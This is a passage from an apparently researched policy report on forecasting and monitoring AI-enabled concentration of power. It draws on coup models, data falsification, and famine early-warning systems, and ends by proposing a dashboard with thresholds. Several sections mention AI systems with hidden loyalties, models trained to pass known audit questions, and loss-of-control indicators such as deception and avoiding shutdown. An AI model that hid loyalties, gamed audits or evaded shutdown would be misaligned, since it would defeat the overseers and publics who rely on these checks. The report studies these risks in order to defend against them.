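The test was also not completely blind. The researchers estimated the weights from earlier years, but they had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. The cleanest evidence comes from four crises they added to their records after building the model. The model raised alarms before three of them.

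*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked between 1995 and 2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. The paper found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model can therefore pass a ten-year test and later lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to AI.

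### CoupCast and V-Dem's machine-learning model

The foundation One Earth Future started CoupCast, which used machine learning to forecast coups and was updated monthly. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, CoupCast's dataset had only about 600 positive examples. The foundation's director came to doubt that the forecasts could have a meaningful effect on policy, and the project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. The project's new director, Jonathan Powell, planned a relaunch for spring 2025, but the available estimates still end in August 2021.

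V-Dem's forecasts cover gradual change as well as coups. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) defines an adverse regime transition as a drop on a four-step scale from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. A country has roughly a 4% chance of one in any two-year period. V-Dem averages the results of three machine-learning methods that draw on over 400 variables. For past forecasts, the researchers trained the models on data from 1970 up to a given year, forecast the next two years, then added a year of data and repeated the process.

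Given one random case that led to a transition and one that didn't, the combined model would give the first a higher risk 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It scored 0.45 on a measure that is roughly its average precision across thresholds, compared with 0.04 for a forecast based only on the base rate. That is a large improvement, but the tests probably overstate it. They used corrected data that no forecaster would have had at the time, because V-Dem revises past scores every year. Some transitions are also small, since a country just above the line between two categories needs only a slight decline to count.

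The latest forecast on the site covers 2022 and 2023, so there is none for 2025, when the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem's other tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, forecasts changes in six separate areas of political life. This suits early warning better than forecasting a single category because some parts of a democracy can decline sharply while others hold steady, as happened in the United States.

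Newer research aims for more frequent updates. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents monthly forecasts of regime breakdown in general and of four specific types. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) uses monthly data on civic life because annual predictors miss fast political changes. It also separates the start of a crisis from its continuation, which is important when comparing models because a model can score well on ongoing wars by predicting that they will continue.

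Two other well-known systems forecast violence. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month. The Early Warning Project, from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. Neither would count a seizure of power as an event unless many people died in it.

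### Checking V-Dem's watchlist

V-Dem's watchlist is a much simpler forecast with only one predictor, the change in a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index. Nord and colleagues list any country whose score has moved at least 0.075, three-quarters of the way to the 0.1 threshold for autocratization or democratization.

V-Dem published the first list of possible autocratizers in March 2025, with seven countries on it. A year later, four of the seven, including Slovakia and Slovenia, had crossed the threshold, so the list's precision was 57%. The other three (Cyprus, Namibia and Russia) were still on the list. Ten countries crossed the threshold in total, so sensitivity was 40%. At most 145 countries could have joined the autocratizers that year, which makes the base rate about 7%.

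These figures look far better than the task force's, but the prediction was easier, because a listed country had already fallen most of the way to the threshold and needed to fall only another 0.025. For the same reason, the list can't give advance warning of a sudden collapse. Vanuatu had the second-largest fall of any country in 2025, after the United States, and appeared on the list only afterwards.

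Guatemala was on the 2025 watchlist as a possible democratizer and became one. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* names it as one of three new democratizers, with Botswana and Mauritius. One year of results is too little to judge the method, and a country's classification can change between reports. Sierra Leone and Sudan counted as autocratizers in the 2025 report but fell just short of the threshold in the 2026 report, so V-Dem moved both to the watchlist.

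| System | What it forecasts | Latest forecast | Are its misses public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force model | Civil war, mass killing, abrupt regime change | Published test ends in 2004 | Yes, by country and year |
| CoupCast | Coups | August 2021 | No tally on its current page |
| V-Dem's transition model | A drop to a lower regime category | 2022 to 2023 | Yes, past forecasts appear beside outcomes |
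| V-Dem's watchlist | Crossing the threshold for a trend | March 2026 | Only by comparing reports |

The watchlist is the only one of these four with a 2026 forecast, and it is also the least ambitious.

### Coups are easier to date than slow declines

A coup usually has a date, which makes forecasts easier to score. Powell and Thyne count illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Totals depend on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Of the 880 attempts, 472 (54%) succeeded.

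Whether a gradual decline counts as an event can depend on the coding rule. The task force counted a shift away from democracy if a country lost at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale. A country that lost one point a year for a decade could fall from 8 to −2 without being counted.

The choice of index matters just as much. Democratic Erosion compares V-Dem's scores with Little and Meng's objective index for Turkey and Brazil. By V-Dem's measure, only five other countries matched Turkey's sharp decline after 2012, while Turkey's score on the objective index stayed about the same from 2000 to 2020. In 2020, Brazil had its worst score since 2000 on one index and its best on the other, so a forecast of decline there would have been right or wrong depending on the index used.

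According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report* (2024), 70% of autocratization episodes in the past 30 years were reversed. If that rate applied to the watchlist, about one in six listed countries would have a decline that didn't reverse (57% would start to decline, and 30% of those declines would continue). Lasting concentration of power is therefore rarer than the events these systems forecast, so warnings about it would be wrong more often.

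### Why rich democracies supply so few cases

The most advanced AI companies are in a rich democracy, the kind of country these models have the least data on. The task force's list of 141 crises includes France in 1958 and the United Kingdom during the conflict in Northern Ireland, but very few others in rich democracies. Sub-Saharan Africa alone accounts for 49 of the crises.

A long record without coups does not prove that the risk is negligible. If 30 rich democracies went 50 years without a successful coup, that would be 1,500 country-years with no events. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the risk at 3 divided by the number of observations, or 0.2% a year per country. At that upper limit, the group would still average one successful coup about every 17 years. The true uncertainty is greater, because years in the same country are not independent.

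Expert judgement can fill part of this gap, but experts can overestimate the risk of harmful events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked forecasts that political scientists made for Bright Line Watch, which surveys them about American democracy. The experts gave 69 harmful events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of them happened. The difference was larger in October 2024, when the figures were 44% and 11%.

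The experts were much better at ranking the events. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%. Little scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Individual experts scored 0.20 and the median forecast 0.17. By this measure the experts' median was no better than the base rate, since giving every event a 22% chance would also have scored about 0.17. Little instead compares the scores with 0.25, the result of always answering 50%.

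Correcting the median for pessimism reduced the score to 0.10. It appears that Little fitted the correction to the same events used to score it, so it may work less well on new ones. It did improve the forecast of whether the Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, would be removed by June 2025. The median put the chance at 50% and the corrected median put it at 14%, and the parliamentarian kept the job.

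### Which predictors would still work with AI

Predictors that measure motives for seizing power should carry over best to AI-enabled power concentration, because AI does not remove the motive that polarised politics gives each side to keep the other out of office. V-Dem's *Democracy Report* (2025) found that polarisation had reached toxic levels in two liberal democracies, France and the United States. The United States then had its record democratic decline, while France did not join the list of autocratizers. Two countries are too few to establish a rate, but polarisation at least differs between rich democracies, while infant mortality barely does.

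Past coups are likely to become less useful for predicting future ones. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* found that a coup in the previous five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. One explanation it gives is that past coups help future plotters coordinate. If AI systems did most plotters' work, coordination would be a smaller obstacle everywhere, including in countries that have never had a coup. The study also found a higher risk of coups where courts constrained the executive more. Leaders who gradually take over the state usually weaken the courts first, so in a model that combined both routes to power, weaker courts could indicate both a lower risk of a coup and a higher risk of a gradual takeover.

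The task force model has a more basic problem, because it forecasts instability and a regime that concentrates power may be stable. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that the model could equally serve as a model of resilience, in which a stable state has high income, little discrimination, peaceful neighbours and a unified political regime. A leader who used AI to silence every opponent might create such a regime. If a polarised partial democracy became a full autocracy and nothing else changed, its estimated odds of instability would fall by a factor of about 37. The model would be working as intended, but the low score would not mean that the country was safe from concentrated power.

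Coup statistics would miss some forms of AI-enabled power concentration. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a president who used AI to escape every check would not have staged a coup, because nobody removed the executive. The head of a company who seized power would not count either, because the definition covers only people within the state. A hidden loyalty in military software would not be an overt attempt until someone used it. In each case the dataset would record no coup, and a forecast of no coup would count as correct.

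Adding AI variables to the models would not solve this yet. A statistical model estimates a predictor's weight from past cases in which the predictor varied, and no past coup took place in a country that could replace its soldiers with machines. Researchers could assume a weight and publish the result as a scenario, but that weight would be based on their judgement rather than on data.

Waiting for the old models to fail would also take too long. Suppose AI raised the annual risk of a successful takeover in each of 30 rich democracies from 0.1% to 1%. If the risks were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of no takeover in the first three years, and forecasts that had missed the tenfold increase in risk would then look accurate.

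## How watched actors hide or distort the evidence

The governments and companies being watched create or can influence the records that provide most evidence on power concentration. They can falsify or withhold data, satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose, or pressure the people who do the measuring.

### Falsified growth figures

Economic growth is a useful test case because nearly every government reports it and satellites can partly check it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official growth with changes in night-time light seen from space, which is very hard to fake. It estimates how much reported GDP rises with a given increase in light. For example, if 10% more light goes with 3% growth in democracies but 4% reported growth in autocracies, and the true relationship is the same everywhere, the autocracies are overstating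 their growth by a third. Martinez's actual estimate is about 35%.

At that rate, a government would report true growth of 4% as 5.4%. After 20 years, its official figures would show an economy about 31% larger than the real one.

Light might also relate to output differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration. Martinez's earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity could not explain the result. The gap was also larger before elections and in years of low growth, which is even more convincing evidence of exaggeration. In a *Q&A* with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot check. Governments did not inflate their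 trade figures in the same way, because other countries record the same trade.

The 35% is an average across many autocracies, so it cannot prove that a particular government lied in a particular year. Researchers also can't use satellites to check figures that have no effect on light, such as how many officials a government has replaced with software.

### What AI developers stopped disclosing

Withholding data is safer for a watched actor than falsifying them, because nobody can later prove a missing number false. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, how they build them and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in this latest edition.

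Much of this fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, many became stricter, and the researchers added low-scoring companies such as xAI. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about 6 points on average. But that average combines gains of 31 and 16 points for IBM and Writer, which do not compete to build the most capable models, with an average loss of about 15 points for the other seven.

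Specific disclosures that disappeared are better evidence of withholding, because they don't depend on how anyone scores them.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) | Nothing about the size |
| OpenAI | Its computing provider, Microsoft Azure | No provider |
| Meta | Number and type of training chips (16,000 Nvidia A100s) | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |

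These companies may be secretive for ordinary reasons that a company with no political ambitions would share. Google told the researchers that publishing its computing figures could reveal trade secrets and help attackers, and copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data.

Outsiders lose information whatever a company's motive for withholding it. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine indicators about computing power. One of these covers how a company divides computing power among its teams, which could help reveal whether a few insiders control an unusual share. OpenAI has since published how much electricity its computers draw, but that figure does not show who inside the company uses them.

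### Goodhart's law and formally legal repression

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control.

In a simple model, an actor's score is M = Q + G, where Q is the quality observers care about and G is the part that comes from actions taken only to raise the score. If Q and G are uncorrelated, the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality is Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(G)). When actors have little reason to raise their scores, G barely varies and the score tracks quality well. If rewards or penalties raise Var(G) to three times Var(Q), only a quarter of the variance in scores reflects quality.

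In earlier editions of the transparency index, companies could earn a point for describing their model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. Stricter rules make the index more useful again, but they also make its results harder to compare from year to year.

Governments can treat legal safeguards the same way. For example, the US tax agency's address check for immigration requests accepted any number of the right length.

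Varol (2015, Iowa Law Review) describes "stealth authoritarianism", in which rulers keep power through the same legal mechanisms that democracies use. Democratic Erosion (2017) lists judicial review, libel suits and electoral laws among Varol's six examples. An observer who counts banned newspapers will miss one that a ruler has bankrupted with libel suits. Varol concludes that existing tools for promoting democracy are of limited use against such methods.

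Politicians in healthy democracies also sue newspapers and change electoral laws, so observers have to judge whether a government uses lawsuits and electoral laws mainly against its opponents. Country experts can make that judgement, though their general pessimism may bias it. Counts of elections or bans depend less on opinion, but a ruler who knows what observers count can avoid doing those things. This is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

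### The dismissal of the US labour statistics chief

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, to 19,000 and 14,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. According to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer* (2025), he said the report was "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

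The government gave a different reason in writing. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) lists past errors, including an 818,000-job downward revision in 2024, but even many errors would not show that anyone had rigged the figures.

Professional bodies replied that revisions are routine because some employers report late. The American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025) collects their responses. It includes an article by Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, who counted ten downward and 26 upward revisions of more than 100,000 jobs in three decades. The article also quotes William Beach, a former commissioner appointed by Trump, as saying that the commissioner has no influence over the figures and first sees them two days before publication.

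In September 2025, the BLS announced that it had overcounted jobs in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) treats this as vindication. The revision supports the complaint about accuracy but is poor evidence of rigging. The first estimates for May and June 2025 were also too high, which made Trump's record look better until August, so the bureau overestimated jobs under both presidents. Good Morning America's *Fact check* adds that the bureau published an earlier downward revision of 818,000 jobs before the 2024 election, not afterwards as Trump claimed. An agency trying to help the party in power would be unlikely to publish it then.

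There is no public evidence that anyone has falsified the job figures since. Critics considered the White House's first nominee to replace McEntarfer partisan and unqualified, and the White House withdrew the nomination. In August 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). But Matsumoto and every later commissioner will know that they could be fired after a disappointing report.

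A monitor that counted only illegal acts might miss McEntarfer's dismissal, because an 1884 law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed". Press coverage is also an unreliable guide. At least 86 news outlets covered her dismissal within four days. In a similar case in 2005, the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics lost his post after refusing to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops, but the American Statistical Association found only about eight articles about it.

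### Budgets and the World Bank's ranking

Governments can also weaken measurement by cutting budgets. Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025) reports that most of the 13 main US statistical agencies had lost 20% to 30% of their staff since fiscal year 2024. The education statistics agency had dismissed all but three employees. These losses were part of wider cuts to the federal workforce, so they do not prove that anyone intended to hide anything. Budget cuts can also affect outside observers, as Freedom House's paused internet coverage shows.

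Sometimes the pressure comes from inside the organisation doing the measuring. In its *Doing Business* reports, the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. China placed 78th in the 2018 edition, with a score of 65.3, according to Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business report* (2021). Its correct rank was 85th. NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* says that the law firm WilmerHale investigated the changes and attributed them to two types of pressure from within the Bank.

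Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that investigators found Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, had pressed for a better ranking for China. Georgieva rejected that finding, and the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her as its head after its own review. The investigators also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. After the investigation, the World Bank (2021) ended the ranking.

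The Bank changed China's data while it was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. A government may be able to influence its rating without contacting the analysts who produce it if their employer depends on that government's money or goodwill.

### How observers can detect distortion

Physical evidence is hardest to fake when the activity is large. A company would struggle to hide a huge data centre because satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power supply. But the photographs cannot show which models are running inside or who instructs them. Physical signs can also change for innocent reasons. A city that installs better-shielded street lamps may look darker from space without becoming poorer.

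Analysts can also compare sources with different incentives. If a government inflates its export figures, they may not match the imports its trading partners recorded. Similarly, analysts can compare a developer's statements to investors with its electricity use and cloud bill. A contradiction shows that at least one source is wrong, though not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence if the sources copied from each other or relied on the same news reports.

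A sudden gap in the data can also be a warning, but agencies stop collecting data for many reasons. In July 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics failed to collect almost 20% of its price data because it lacked resources, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The pattern of the gaps can help distinguish a lack of resources from concealment. Suppose an agency publishes 100 data series, five of them politically sensitive, and a budget cut ends ten. If the agency chose the ten at random, the chance of losing at least three of the sensitive five would be about 0.7%. Losing that many would be suspicious, though the agency might have ended them because they were the most expensive. Observers need to list the sensitive series in advance, because almost any series can seem sensitive once it has disappeared.

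Insiders can reveal things that comparing data would not, such as who ordered a change and why. But they may be slow to report what they know. World Bank staff reported the *Doing Business* irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the Bank published China's altered rank. Leaked documents can also be forged or selective, so investigators should check them against records the source did not control.

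### Whether to publish the indicators

Publishing an indicator's method lets outsiders find its mistakes, but also shows the people it covers how to improve their scores. Statisticians could answer the president's charge that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had rigged its figures partly because the bureau publishes its methods. If the methods had been secret, the public would have had to decide whether to believe the bureau or the president without being able to check.

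The transparency index's researchers were similarly open, giving companies all 100 indicators with sample answers. IBM, which scored 95, copied the format of the samples almost every time. This did little harm, because a company still had to disclose real information to earn most of the points. The same openness would ruin a test for secret loyalties, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

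Keeping an indicator private protects it from this kind of gaming, but the public then can't tell whether it is biased or whether the monitor has ignored a warning. The public likewise can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Monitors can reduce the conflict by publishing their methods but keeping the exact sample secret until the test is over. Tax authorities similarly publish the rules but not the names of the people they will audit. A monitor auditing an AI model could deposit the questions with a court beforehand, publish them with the results, and write new ones for the next round. The court's copy would prove that nobody had changed the questions to suit the answers. The public would still have to trust the monitor during the test, and a leak could spoil the test.

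The case for keeping an indicator secret is strongest when an actor can easily change its score without changing its behaviour, as with a model's answers to known questions. The case is much weaker for facts such as who can dismiss an inspector or how many people must approve a search. To improve its score on these, a government would have to change the rules, and outsiders could then check whether officials followed them.

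## Designing a monitoring dashboard and thresholds for action

Even reliable evidence of AI-enabled power concentration can help prevent it only if someone has decided which signs to watch and who must act when they change. Nobody has settled these questions, but AI forecasters, intelligence analysts and famine-relief agencies have worked on similar problems.

### Finding warning signs by mapping causes

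*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing early warning signs. The title refers to the canaries that miners used to detect bad air.

Researchers first ask a varied group of experts which obstacles still prevent the feared event, and treat overcoming each one as a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries, or early warning signs, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that later milestones cannot bypass.

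One of their examples is voter manipulation. They suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns, who know what limits them. In 2021, a likely answer was that voters stopped chatting with bots once they recognised them, so better language processing would have been a canary, or early warning sign. AI systems have since become fluent, yet eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an AI assistant barely moved voters' opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so language was apparently not the only bottleneck.

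The method also applies to power concentration. Suppose we fear that a leader could arrest opponents without help from anyone who might refuse. The leader would need software to find the opponents and machines to detain them, but these would not be enough if independent officials controlled the systems' instructions. The leader's personal control of those instructions is therefore a bottleneck, and a legislature can check for it long before the machines are ready.

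Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. For their second example, human-level AI, they used interviews with 25 experts to find the milestones but drew the arrows between them themselves, so they did not test whether a group of experts could agree on a map. The method also assumes that some time passes between the canary and the harm. They acknowledge that a good map could speed up the developments it warns of. A map of routes to power could similarly help someone planning to follow one.

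### Warning levels borrowed from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies use a method called "indications and warning" to look for signs of an approaching attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts it to AI. In this method, an indicator is a behaviour that would signal danger in theory, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The institute lists seven indicators, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications have appeared only in research. By Level 3, they form a consistent pattern across systems in ordinary use, and at Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

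Separating indicators from indications would also help a monitor of power concentration. The monitor could list "one person can change a model's training goals alone" as an indicator and record an indication only after someone documented a case.

The warning levels are less suitable because the institute designed them for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the limits its operators set. A military system that carried out every illegal order a president gave would be under control and could stay at Level 0. The levels also rise mainly as incidents accumulate, but an AI system with a secret loyalty might cause no incidents until someone used it to seize power.

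### Whether a dedicated monitor exists

No established monitor of AI-enabled power concentration appears to exist. *The AI Power Disparity Index* found no index that tracks how AI shifts power, and its own index is still a proposal.

Some existing projects cover part of the subject. In May 2026, the OECD's incident monitor used news articles to list the concentration of AI infrastructure as a hazard (OECD, *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks*, 2026). The *Concentration Index* from Artificial Intelligence Monitor, an anonymous website, rates concentration as "extreme" for computing power and "moderate" for applications. Neither project appears to require anyone to respond when a rating changes.

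### How experts declare a famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a useful precedent because it uses thresholds set in advance to turn disputed evidence into a public declaration. It has five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), from the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), gives three conditions for famine in an area: at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people per 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease.

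Local analysts cannot declare a famine by themselves. Four to six independent experts lead a review of the evidence, which usually takes two to three weeks, and the IPC then publishes their report. Disagreement among the analysts can also trigger a review. In November 2020, analysts in South Sudan disagreed about six counties and requested a quality check. A famine review began two days later (IPC 2020).

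Reviewers sometimes reject a warning. In May 2024, they found FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza implausible because the evidence was too uncertain, and said they could not determine whether conditions had passed the famine thresholds (World Peace Foundation 2024).

Analysts can use the label "Famine Likely" when data are missing but famine is probably occurring, though even this label requires some evidence. IPC's *Sudan* (2025) reports that conditions in the besieged town of Dilling were probably similar to those in Kadugli, which was in famine, but analysts had too little data to classify Dilling. The same analysis projected that the number of Sudanese facing severe hunger would fall slightly in early 2026, mainly because analysts could not classify areas where about 841,000 people lived. A dashboard for power concentration should therefore never display missing data as a good result.

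### Why warnings of famine failed

*The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports that the United Nations declared famine in July 2011 after 11 months of escalating warnings. About 258,000 people died. Analysts had specifically warned of famine in March (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012), but aid did not increase substantially until the declaration, when it was too late to prevent the famine.

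The main obstacles were political. Western donors wanted to weaken al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the worst-affected areas, and funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Aid workers feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law, and al-Shabaab banned several agencies. Seal and Bailey conclude that agencies can respond in time only if they are present, can reach the people in need, and have enough money, operational capacity and legal protection. An AI regulator would need much the same. A warning about a developer would achieve little if the regulator had no right to enter the company or no staff who could understand its training records.

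Bailey, in *Managing Famine Risk*, argues that delay is often a rational political choice. Donors may fear criticism for wasting money, or expect someone else to pay. Bailey recommends that organisations record and justify every decision, including decisions not to respond. Seal and Bailey also suggest funds that pay out automatically when a warning reaches an agreed level, so that politicians can't block the money at that point.

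Governments may also obstruct the monitor. The affected country's government usually leads the IPC's analysis (Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*). In November 2024, the IPC announced that its own experts would take over within two weeks if evidence pointed to famine and a government was interfering or delaying (CNBC Africa). A month later, Sudan's government suspended its participation just before a report expected to show famine spreading (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, 2024, *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*). The government accused the IPC of undermining "Sudan's sovereignty and dignity" (International IDEA 2024). The experts still published their findings, but in November 2026 Sudan remained one of the five places facing the gravest threats (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

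### Combining several signs

Suppose a country's courts, legislature and AI auditors each receive a score from 0 (no effective check) to 1 (a strong check), and the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 0.63. Their geometric mean, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, is 0.43. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the weak score, but neither mean shows which safeguard is weak. Three scores of 0.43 would have the same geometric mean but call for a very different response.

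A composite index, which combines several indicators into a single score by a stated rule, also depends on its weights. If the failed safeguard counts for 20% of a weighted arithmetic mean, the country scores 0.74. If it counts for 50%, the country scores 0.50. *The AI Power Disparity Index* recommends following a ten-step handbook for such indices, which includes testing how much the results depend on choices such as the weights. Testing makes an index more transparent, but the score still does not show which safeguard failed.

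Separate dials show which indicator has changed, but politicians can point to whichever dial suits them, and with enough dials, one will usually look alarming. A monitor can reduce both problems by deciding in advance how many signs must appear together to trigger action. The table assumes three independent signs, each with a 70% chance of appearing in a real case and a 5% chance of appearing in a year with no real threat.

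| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases caught | Quiet years with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 97% | 14% |
| Any two signs | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three signs | 34% | 0.01% |

Requiring two signs looks like the best compromise here, but its advantage depends on the signs being independent. If the three signs always appeared together, every rule would catch 70% of real cases and give a false alarm in 5% of quiet years, no better than using a single sign. Ratings from experts who read the same news can easily move together. A monitor should therefore require signs from different kinds of source, such as an expert rating and an access log.

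If a dashboard raises an alarm only when every sign is present, a ruler can prevent the alarm by hiding just one. A composite index is useful for an annual public report, but each indicator should have its own alarm. One sign should be enough to start an investigation, and drastic action should normally require at least two.

### When a warning justifies action

The cost-loss rule gives the probability above which a response is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the harm is coming, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the harm is coming. Acting costs C whether or not the warning is right, and it avoids an expected loss of pL, so it is worthwhile when pL > C, or p > C/L.

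Suppose an alarm goes off because one official may have gained sole control of the AI system that runs a benefits agency. An outside audit of who can change the system's instructions would cost $2 million and avoid $1 billion of harm if the suspicion is right. The audit is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right is above 0.2%. Switching the system off for three months and paying people to do its work would cost $3 billion and avoid $20 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile only if that probability is above 15%.

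If such an alarm is right 7.5% of the time, as in the earlier example of a forecasting model, the agency should order the audit but leave the system on. If the audit finds a hidden instruction and the probability that the alarm is right rises to 40%, switching the system off costs $3 billion and avoids an expected loss of $8 billion.

Cremer and Whittlestone similarly prefer a low threshold for canaries, because they would rather waste some money on monitoring than miss a major change. This makes sense for audits but not for shutdowns, so a dashboard needs more than one threshold, with the least disruptive responses triggered first.

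### A sample dashboard

The table shows what a dashboard for one country might look like. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Sign | Source | Updated | Blind spot | Illustrative threshold | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker courts or legislature | V-Dem's expert ratings | Yearly | Power held by companies | Either score falls by 0.1 within two years | Legislature's constitutional committee |
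| New surveillance systems | Public contracts | Quarterly | Secret purchases and new uses of old systems | A system covers a million people without independent approval | Data protection authority |
| Access to citizens' records | Access logs and court filings | Monthly | Copies kept outside the logged systems | One official can search a million people's records alone | Inspector general |
| Automated security decisions | Random samples taken by a cleared inspector | Every six months | Systems hidden from the inspector | Officials approve half of the software's proposals in under ten seconds each | Legislature's intelligence committee |
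| Supplier dependence | Tests of substitute systems | Yearly | Models inside other companies' products | An essential function has no tested substitute | National audit office |
| Concentrated computing power | Outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's | Quarterly | Who inside a company uses it | One developer uses a quarter of the world's AI compute | Competition authority |
| Control of model training | Auditors inside the company | Monthly | Records the company withholds | One person can change training goals alone | AI regulator |
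| Slanted AI assistants | Repeated test questions | Weekly | Personalised answers | Answers favour the owner in three tests running | Media regulator |

Most of these thresholds are educated guesses, because there are too few past cases to calibrate them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a similar approach to dangerous AI capabilities, in which companies and others estimate where to set "tripwires" and refine them over time. But researchers can test the threshold for courts and legislatures by applying it to V-Dem's historical data and counting the false alarms. Nobody appears to publish regular figures for automated security decisions, tested substitutes or slant in assistants, so a monitor would have to start collecting them.

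The table leaves out the share of government revenue that depends on ordinary people, because it changes slowly and tax policy can easily distort it. This measure belongs in a yearly report.

V-Dem's latest ratings would have triggered the first threshold for the United States. Congress would have been required to respond, even though its weakness was what triggered the threshold. Each row therefore needs a second body that takes over if the first does nothing within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. For the first row, this could be a court with the power to order a public hearing.

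### Who should run it

*The AI Power Disparity Index* suggests that an established project, such as Stanford's AI Index, could host the work, with experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. Industry and government experts know things outsiders don't, but their employers are among those the dashboard would monitor. It would be safer to let companies and governments supply data and correct factual errors, while a separate panel without financial ties to them decides whether conditions have crossed a threshold. Different institutions could appoint the panel's members for staggered terms, so that no single leader could replace them all at once.

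FEWS NET's recent history shows why funding matters as much as appointments. It closed in January 2025, after nearly 40 years, when the Trump administration cut its USAID funding (Feinstein International Center, *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention*). It came back months later, and its management was expected to move to the State Department (Devex, *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*). In August 2026, *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, 2026) reported that FEWS NET had stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, and had then said it would resume in September.

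A monitor could limit its losses if a funder withdrew by accepting no more than 20% of its budget from any one source. It should also keep copies of its data in several countries in case a hostile government seizes its servers.

### Too many alarms, and partisan ones

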